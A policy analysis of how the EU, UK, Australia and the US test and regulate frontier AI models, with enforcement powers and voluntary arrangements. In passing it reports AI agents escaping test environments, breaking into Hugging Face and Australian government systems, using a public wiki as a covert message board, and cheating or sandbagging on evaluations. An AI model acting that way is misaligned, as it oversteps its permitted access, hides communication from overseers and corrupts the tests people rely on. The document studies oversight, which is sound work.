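Countries could accept each other's measurements of an AI model but judge its risk for themselves. Medicine offers a partial precedent, as the EU and the United States recognise many of each other's factory inspections but decide separately which medicines to approve. Tests of a model's hacking ability would be a better place to start than tests of its safeguards, because they depend less on local law and on what reviewers consider acceptable.

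### One common test or several

A common test costs less than separate national tests, and a developer has to hand over its model only once. Small institutes get results they could not afford to produce themselves. Companies cannot pick the most flattering of several scores, and regulators do not have to work out whether a difference between two countries' results comes from the model or the method.

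The pilot is also the best argument against relying on a single team. If Singapore alone had run the maths test, 89.9% would have been the official score, and the problem might have gone unnoticed. A single test also gives developers one target to train for, and whoever runs it has a lot of influence over what counts as a risk.

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. They found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them, although Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

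When several countries test the same model, they need a rule for combining their results. Suppose that each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model and a 30% chance of missing a dangerous one, and that the errors are independent. If three countries test the model and treat it as dangerous when any test flags it, the chance of wrongly flagging a safe model rises to 14%, but the chance of missing a dangerous one falls to 3%. If at least two tests must flag it, the chance of a wrong flag is 0.7% and the chance of a miss is 22%, both lower than for a single test. Much of this benefit disappears if all three countries use the same faulty tasks or the same lenient judge.

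The two approaches can be combined. At least two institutes could run the same small core test separately and compare their logs before publishing, as the pilot teams did. Each could then add private tests in its own languages and on the risks that worry it most. The core test would show whether the institutes' measurements agree, and the private tests would make it harder for a developer to prepare for all the tests.

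## An evaluator inside the regulator: the European Union

Unlike most members of the Network, the EU's AI Office can test a model and then use the result against the company that sells it. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai explains. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

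The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models from theft.

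### From a request for documents to a test

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe helps unskilled people break into hospital networks. Under Article 91, it can demand the records the developer has to keep, including those of the developer's own tests, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It will usually have talked to the developer first. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported before August that "technical compliance dialogues" were the Office's main tool and would continue, with formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

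Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but it does not need the developer's agreement.

The Office's own staff can do the testing, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel. Someone from a private testing firm or a non-profit could therefore examine a model under a legal right of access that their employer would not have on its own. The developer must provide access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention a version of the model without safeguards, so the Office would have to argue that this wording covers one.

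The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office can then use any of its powers after informing the Board, but it does not have to. An alert does put the suspicion on record, though, so ignoring it would be awkward for the Office if something later went wrong. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

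Leads can come from elsewhere too. The Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on somebody else's model.

### Orders, recalls and fines

If the test confirms the suspicion about the hospital networks, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not repeat that condition for a recall. But a company would very probably challenge a recall in court, and without test evidence the Commission would struggle to show that the recall was proportionate.

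According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order. The developer can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. In the hospital case, the developer might offer to make its filters stricter and have an outside party test them every three months. That could reduce the danger sooner than a fine would, provided the Office can tell whether the filters work.

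Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises the powers in English). The 3% limit is the higher one for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine developers for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. The maximum is the same as for breaking the main rules, so a developer has less reason to refuse a test it expects to fail.

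### What the Code asks of developers' own tests

The Office can test only a few models itself, so most of its evidence will come from developers. The Act says little about how they should run their tests. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign. Besides the measurable risk levels mentioned earlier, its Safety and Security chapter asks developers of models with systemic risk to do the following:

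- Assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.
- Match their elicitation to what real attackers could manage, and guard against sandbagging.
- Include open-ended testing, which may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
- Have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well.

A developer can skip the independent test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Few organisations are qualified to do the hardest evaluations, so developers may be able to use this second exception often.

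The developer sends its results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model cheated in 5% of its runs, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five samples showed it. The Office can ask for more samples, and with 60 that chance falls to about 5%.

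The Code also sets specific deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a developer has five days to report a serious cyber security breach and ten days to report a death.

### Companies that have not signed

Companies that do not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined when it came out in July 2025, must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing the company's own measures with the Code and explaining the gaps. They also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how these companies work.

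For signatories, the Office mainly checks whether they are keeping the Code's commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, although Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the Code as creating "a presumption of compliance".

### The requests of 24 August

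The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may ignore without being fined, though it may not answer falsely. The Office's procedure seems similar. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company does not reply, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

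Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The EU sent information requests to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Separate questions covered copyright and training data.

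The Commission did not name the companies that received the requests. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in such talks, and in September the Commission had still not disclosed whether either had received a formal request. The first round may therefore not have included the two companies whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

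The Office followed up in October by sending both companies requests about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November it sent further questions, which Uuk (2026) lists in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

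### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes its test environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a cyber test of an unreleased model. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use.

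I think the Commission has the better argument where the model is already on sale or later reaches the market, because the duty to assess risks from development would mean little if the Office could not ask about them. Its case is much weaker for a model the company never releases. The same exclusion could obstruct an Article 92 evaluation before launch. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not make a developer wait for the Office's approval.

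### No known compulsory evaluation

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, several civil society groups were still urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to removal from the market and fines.

ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, has also tested frontier models with their developers' consent. Before the Commission's powers applied, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while talks with Anthropic had not got that far, KFGO reported. Nobody had yet decided who would use OpenAI's offer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* named the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and ENISA as candidates. By 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's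 GPT-6 Astra and was testing them.

ENISA cannot fine an AI developer or recall a model. But if ENISA found something alarming, the AI Office could open its own investigation and demand the access it needed. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

### A small unit with a large workload

The AI safety unit, which is responsible for evaluating frontier models, had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an earlier parliamentary answer, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said the unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, and the whole Office more than 140. The Japanese institute's estimate that the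 whole Office had about 60 staff in March is hard to reconcile with her answer.

By any of these counts, the unit is far smaller than UK AISI, which does no enforcement work. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released four major models between 3 and 22 September. The European unit would have to read the developers' reports on such models, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases, on top of any testing it does itself.

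The Commission has outside help. ENISA supports its cyber work, the scientific panel advises it, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become its lead scientific adviser on matters including model testing. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run a whole evaluation. But its own staff would still have to decide what to test, judge whether the result was sound and defend it against a company's lawyers. About 40 people could probably manage one or two thorough evaluations at a time, but they could not test every important model before its successor came out.

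### Whose definition of safe?

Martino Lena argues that more access will not solve a deeper problem, which is that the Office enforces the Act using definitions that the developers largely wrote. Under the Code, for example, developers must justify their risk levels but can decide for themselves what counts as an adequate justification. They can then present a value judgment as a technical finding.

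Her example of OpenAI counting Astra's refusals as successes is weak, because OpenAI disclosed the choice, which erred on the side of caution. Her second example is stronger. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released it anyway, relying on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A better test might measure the loss of monitoring more precisely, but it could not determine how much loss is acceptable.

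The case for leaving definitions to developers is that fixed standards would soon be out of date. Martino Lena partly accepts this. She wants the Office to list the points in a model's life cycle where such choices arise, publish that list, and make each developer explain and justify its choices. The Office could then see which developer's choices differed from the rest. A developer could explain its choices honestly and still set a lax threshold, so the Office would also need to say when it considers a choice unacceptable.

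The open letter raises the related problem that nobody checks many of the facts developers report, such as how much computing power they used or how a model scored. Article 92 could help because it lets the Office define its own test and compare the result with the developer's, but the problem remains until the Office does so.

### Learning from a blog

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post", Yicai reported. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials disputed his account, and one said in a report carried by Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public.

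Benifei may not have known about the private warnings. If the officials are right, the system worked to the extent that the companies told the regulator first. But the Commission depended on the companies to tell it, and a later case is less reassuring. On 5 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident in time.

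### Hungary's proposal

In October, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work with developers while they were building and testing a model. The experts would assess risks and could slow or stop the development of a model they considered too dangerous. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that on 1 December the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive had recently proposed something similar, including a role for independent experts.

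The July incidents exposed a weakness that the team would address, which is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The team would also have much more power than the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, who cannot stop anything. But the proposal goes well beyond Article 93, which concerns a model's availability in the EU, and would almost certainly need new legislation. Most frontier models come from American companies, and an EU law cannot by itself put European officials into an office in San Francisco. The EU could require companies to admit the officials as a condition of selling in Europe, but the companies or the White House might refuse.

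Staffing would be another difficulty. Teams of four at just five developers would need 20 people, about half the present safety unit.

### What national authorities oversee

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, but only some of the products built on them. Under the rules on transparency and banned practices, which already apply, it oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while a national authority normally oversees a bank's chatbot that uses another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

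National authorities will also oversee most "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for these dates to allow time for guidance and technical standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

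Many countries also need the time. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for enforcing the Act, though the deadline was August 2025. Poland's draft law would set up a commission with powers to inspect companies and impose penalties, but The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that it had only reached a parliamentary committee.

The Act gives national authorities several ways to get a system tested. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and test data, and its source code if those are not enough. They can call on the scientific panel's experts, possibly for a fee. The Act also provides for EU testing support structures to give them independent technical advice. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

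Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants. A national authority could test the tool with matched applications that differ only in the candidate's age, and would not need anything like UK AISI's cyber ranges. If the fault seemed to come from the underlying model, the authority would need help from the AI Office, which is already short of testers.

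## Evaluators that advise regulators: the United Kingdom and Australia

In Britain and Australia, several bodies share the work that the EU gives to its AI Office. Each country has a specialist institute that tests AI models but cannot issue binding orders. It passes its findings to developers, ministers, security agencies and regulators, who decide whether to act, mostly under laws that predate the technology.

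Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased model would help unskilled people break into hospital networks. The developer may respond by strengthening its safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can warn hospitals to patch their software, and ministers can ask the company to wait. If someone later steals patients' records, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can investigate whether the hospital protected the records properly. But neither UK AISI nor any of these authorities has a clear power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

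### Where UK AISI's findings go

Developers are the first to receive the evaluators' findings, and the evidence that evaluators have influence is strongest for developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the companies gave the testers deep access to their systems.

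Both companies published accounts that month. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes or retrained filters. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it restructured its safeguards as a result. In these cases a particular finding led to a particular change, which is much better evidence of the testing's effect than a general improvement in safety would be. But the companies chose what to publish, and they had little reason to list any findings they had rejected.

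In a Lords debate in January 2026, the government said that its work with companies, the national security community and other countries had improved the security of AI models (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). That may well be true, but developers also employ their own testers and pay private firms, so the government cannot take credit for all of the improvement.

UK AISI's director said in March 2025 that companies cooperate because they want to know about any dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This motive works well for a jailbreak, which the company also wants to fix, but less well for a finding that gives it a reason to delay a profitable model by three months.

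Ministers are the second audience. The clearest public example is the institute's November letter to the Prime Minister. The letter probably did not lead to the £500 million package that the Prime Minister cited around the same time, because the package was already in the Budget. Earlier private advice may have contributed to it.

The NCSC and UK AISI work together closely. They have published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI, and on adapting the cyber security practice of vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The NCSC also helped AISI tighten its security after AISI's own test incident. A finding about hacking can therefore reach people who know how to act on it, though they usually respond by protecting the targets because they cannot change the model.

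### Regulators and the gap between sectors

It is harder to trace how evaluators' advice reaches sector regulators. Britain has regulators for communications, personal data, medicines, financial services and other sectors, and each can act on AI within its own field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the resulting law "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates it. It also finds that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

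This makes it hard to decide who should receive a finding about a general-purpose model. A hospital regulator can tell hospitals to stop using the model, but that would not stop the attacker in the earlier example, who does not work for a hospital.

In the meantime, ministers can urge regulators to use the powers they already have. In the Lords debate, the government said that the Technology Secretary had urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, to use its existing powers to make chatbots safe for children. Those powers cover only chatbots within the scope of the Online Safety Act, and the government was also considering what more it could do about the remaining risks. Ministers can urge a regulator to act without any finding from UK AISI, so this is not evidence that the institute's tests influenced Ofcom.

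A government witness told the UK Parliament's human rights committee that the government intends to build expertise in the public sector first, particularly through UK AISI, and then regulate quickly where things go wrong. The witness argued that "static forms of regulation" may be poorly suited to the future. This approach makes sense for harms that a regulator can see and correct, such as a chatbot's bad advice, but less sense for a model whose developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

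No British regulator appears to have publicly changed a rule or penalised a company because of a UK AISI test. The nearest candidate for a legal change is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced after the summer's incidents.

### Why UK AISI does not ask for mandates

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out its position on 12 October 2026 in "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". It said that recent rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It wants to work with developers on the most urgent new practices and controls. It presents its role as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort, and is not trying to make these measures compulsory.

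The statement is more a description of a division of labour than an argument against regulation. The institute is a technical body that depends on the companies' goodwill, and asking for compulsory rules would be a political act. Its advice could still become binding, because best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". A government could then put such a standard into a contract or refer to it in a law.

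There is also a technical argument for waiting, since a rule written in October 2026 might require a type of monitoring that no longer works by the following summer. But developers can ignore best practice in the meantime, and a developer that does so may be the one that needs it most. If risks arise during development, a test just before release also comes too late for some of them, even when the institute gets the model on time.

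### The committee's ten gaps

Five weeks later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a firmer line in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689. Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the report is hard to dismiss as an opposition attack.

The inquiry had opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with UK AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). UK AISI and senior officials appeared last.

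The committee praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the public authorities disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps, which fall into four groups:

| Concern | Gaps | Position without new powers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No statutory power to obtain models | UK AISI needs the developer's consent |
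| Verification | No independent verification of safety claims; no required evidence of safety before release | The developer largely decides what to test and who checks it |
| Incident reporting | No mandatory reports; too little protection for whistleblowers | The company usually decides whether to tell the government, unless another law applies, such as data protection |
| Power to act | No definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds; weak controls on internal use, training and containment; no power to restrict or halt deployment; weak safeguards for irreversible release; inadequate liability and redress | Ministers can ask a company to change course |

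Half the gaps concern the power to act on findings. A law that gave UK AISI access to every model would close only the first gap. If the institute then proved that a model was dangerous, it would still depend on the company agreeing to address the danger.

The committee makes recommendations on each gap and thinks that five approaches may be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
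- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a system infringes
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

It also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It opened a call for evidence on a convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

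The duty to prevent harm could be the most important of these measures, because it would apply even where nobody had foreseen the particular danger. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because a regulator would have to show what a developer should reasonably have known and done. UK AISI's evaluations would be obvious evidence for either side. The committee is also right to ask for definitions of acceptable harm. Without them, a company could not tell in advance whether its model complied, and a regulator could not easily defend a decision to stop the model.

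### The Government's reply

On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

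By December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was ruling out some legal measures on AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). On 6 December he told the BBC that a legal step that cut off Britain's access to frontier models would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and Reynolds did not think a country could legislate alone. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also rejected compulsory outside testing before release.

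Reynolds and the committee agree on much of the background. The committee itself writes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But Reynolds and the committee disagree about how Britain should respond.

The committee wants UK AISI to have access to models before release, while Reynolds is worried about whether British companies, hospitals and security teams can use them afterwards. A law that made testing compulsory to secure UK AISI's access could lead developers to launch elsewhere first, which would delay access for other British users.

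Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith also reports that somebody used OpenAI's tools in October to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Defenders who get such tools late may be fixing faults that attackers already know about.

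But the same figures suggest that Britain already loses some access without a frontier AI law. If stricter rules explain the whole difference between Britain and the EU, they account for four delayed or withheld releases in every 100. That may be acceptable, depending on which releases they are, since a one-day delay to a minor update would count the same as losing the year's best model. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could more easily do without it.

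Reynolds's objection is strongest against compulsory testing before release and powers to stop a launch. It is much weaker against incident reporting and whistleblower protection, since neither has to delay a release. The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents. The government could start with reporting and whistleblower protection, and learn how developers react before deciding on testing and powers to stop a launch.

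### A narrower power in a cyber bill

The government has been seeking some compulsory powers. On 19 October, a week after UK AISI said it did not want to mandate requirements, ministers tabled the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

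Smith describes much broader powers, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The law might cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Her article is a critical opinion piece, and she objects that the clause appeared at the last main stage for amendments and left Parliament little time to examine it.

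The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause can have a modest purpose and grant wide powers. The scope of those powers would depend on the secondary legislation. On paper, the clause also fits with what Reynolds said in December, since it would apply to models through their use in essential services and would not require every model to pass a test before release.

Someone would have to carry out the tests under such a power, and UK AISI is the obvious candidate. The institute would then no longer be only a "constructive partner" to developers. Anyone planning to rely on these powers should check that the clause survived the bill's final stages and that the necessary regulations are in force.

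### Australia's institute

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped that approach and decided to rely on existing laws instead. It also set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute that was due to open in early 2026.

The institute's job is to test advanced AI, follow emerging risks and share what it learns with the rest of government. Regulators keep their existing responsibilities. If an online shop's chatbot invents discounts, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can treat this as misleading conduct, whatever technology produced it. The eSafety Commissioner deals with online harms such as abusive material, and the Information Commissioner handles privacy. The institute can help these regulators understand how a system failed and whether other products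 are likely to fail in the same way.

General laws already come with courts, penalties and experienced staff, and they do not become obsolete when developers change their methods. But they mostly apply after a company has wronged somebody. A model that could help criminals attack hospitals may break no consumer or privacy law when it goes on sale, so Australia has much the same gap as Britain.

The Australian institute's budget of A$29.9 million is small for this work, well under half of what the American non-profit METR raised in funding commitments in six months. Running a model through a finished cyber range may cost only a few hundred dollars, but building a range like Zero Energy takes months of specialist work. An institute of this size therefore gains a lot by using other people's methods.

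In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings, according to AISI's list of publications. Australia had already joined the Network's cyber tests, and its institute has its own agreements with frontier developers.

It is safer for Australia to adopt British testing methods than to rely on British test results, because another interruption like the one in September would leave both countries without tests of unreleased models. The agreement's published description mentions best practice and research findings but does not promise Australia access to any model.

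### The September intrusion

These arrangements were tested in Australia in September 2026. On 23 September, CNN reported a hack there by an OpenAI agent, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the report as an example of agents "hacking governments". The British committee also writes that AI agents have accessed government systems, but does not name a country in that passage.

These references support the claim that an intrusion took place, but they do not establish how the agent got in, who stopped it or what Australia's institute did. Its contribution remains unverified, and the case should not count as either a success or a failure of the Australian model until someone has answered a few questions:

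1. Had the institute tested this agent or a similar one, and had it warned government departments? An earlier warning that they acted on would be good evidence that advice works. An ignored warning would point to a problem with the recipients.
2. Who obtained the agent's logs? If OpenAI refused to give the institute what it asked for, that would be direct evidence for a legal power.
3. Did the institute explain why the agent acted as it did? The Australian Signals Directorate would be expected to lead the technical response, so a quiet institute would not necessarily have been idle.
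4. Did a regulator use the institute's analysis in an investigation or to change its guidance?

The Directorate published its advice on securing AI test environments seven weeks after CNN's report. The incident may have influenced that advice, but the British and American incidents of July may have too. Because the advice does not cover agents in everyday use, its relevance to the incident depends on what the agent was doing when it gained access.

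### How much the silence proves

Much of this advice is confidential, so the lack of public examples does not show that regulators ignore either institute. A developer may fix a fault before release, or a regulator may drop a bad idea after a phone call, and nobody outside would hear of it.

The lack of a public example of an institute influencing regulators is only weak evidence that it has no influence. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the institute has influence or that it doesn't. If it does, suppose there is a 30% chance that a public example would appear within three years. If it doesn't, suppose there is a 5% chance that something would look like one. If no example appears in that time, the probability that the institute has influence falls from 50% to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. For an institute less than a year old, the two chances might be 5%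 and 1%, and the probability would fall only to 49%. These inputs are guesses, but the lack of an example would be strong evidence only if influence usually became public.

The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic do show that an institute without powers can change how developers protect their models. But there is no public case in which UK AISI wanted a developer to delay or withdraw a model, the developer disagreed, and the institute's advice prevailed. Powers would matter most in such a disagreement, and the fixes are little evidence of how one would end because both sides wanted them.

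Australia's record is too short for a similar judgement. Its institute has a sensible mandate and useful partners, but these are evidence only of its potential.

Both institutes could make their influence easier to judge, without revealing secrets, by publishing each year how many serious findings they sent to developers and regulators, how many led to a change, and how many the recipient rejected. If UK AISI reported 40 findings and 36 fixes, for example, outsiders would know to ask what happened to the other four.

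## Security agencies and state laws: the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office. Its security agencies test models under an executive order that developers do not have to follow. CAISI, the small federal centre for AI measurement, tests them under voluntary agreements. The bodies with legal powers over developers, mainly state attorneys general and the federal consumer regulator, do not test models.

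### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber security agency CISA 60 days to do two things.

The agencies had to build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

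They also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The public launch may come later still.

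Thirty days is enough to run existing tests. Twelve consecutive runs of Britain's Zero Energy range at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would take about eight days. But that range took five months to build, so a reviewer who discovers an unfamiliar ability in the second week will have to improvise a test for it.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this section to require licences, but the clause does not limit any powers they have under other laws.

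They used one of those powers the same month. According to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg, American export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline temporarily in June, and OpenAI made major changes to its newest Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the measures were excessive for the risk. The framework is therefore less voluntary in practice than on paper, because a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now has to consider what officials might do if it refuses.

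### Risks the order leaves out

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as covered. The order also sets up no tests of whether safeguards hold or whether an agent tampers with checks on its own work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to security against threats such as cyber attacks. It adds that even the cyber review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

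The framework is secret, but some of its contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that leading companies agreed to it at the White House on 4 August. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined.

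Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. The government can still test them, but only after release. Some developers of open models also fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

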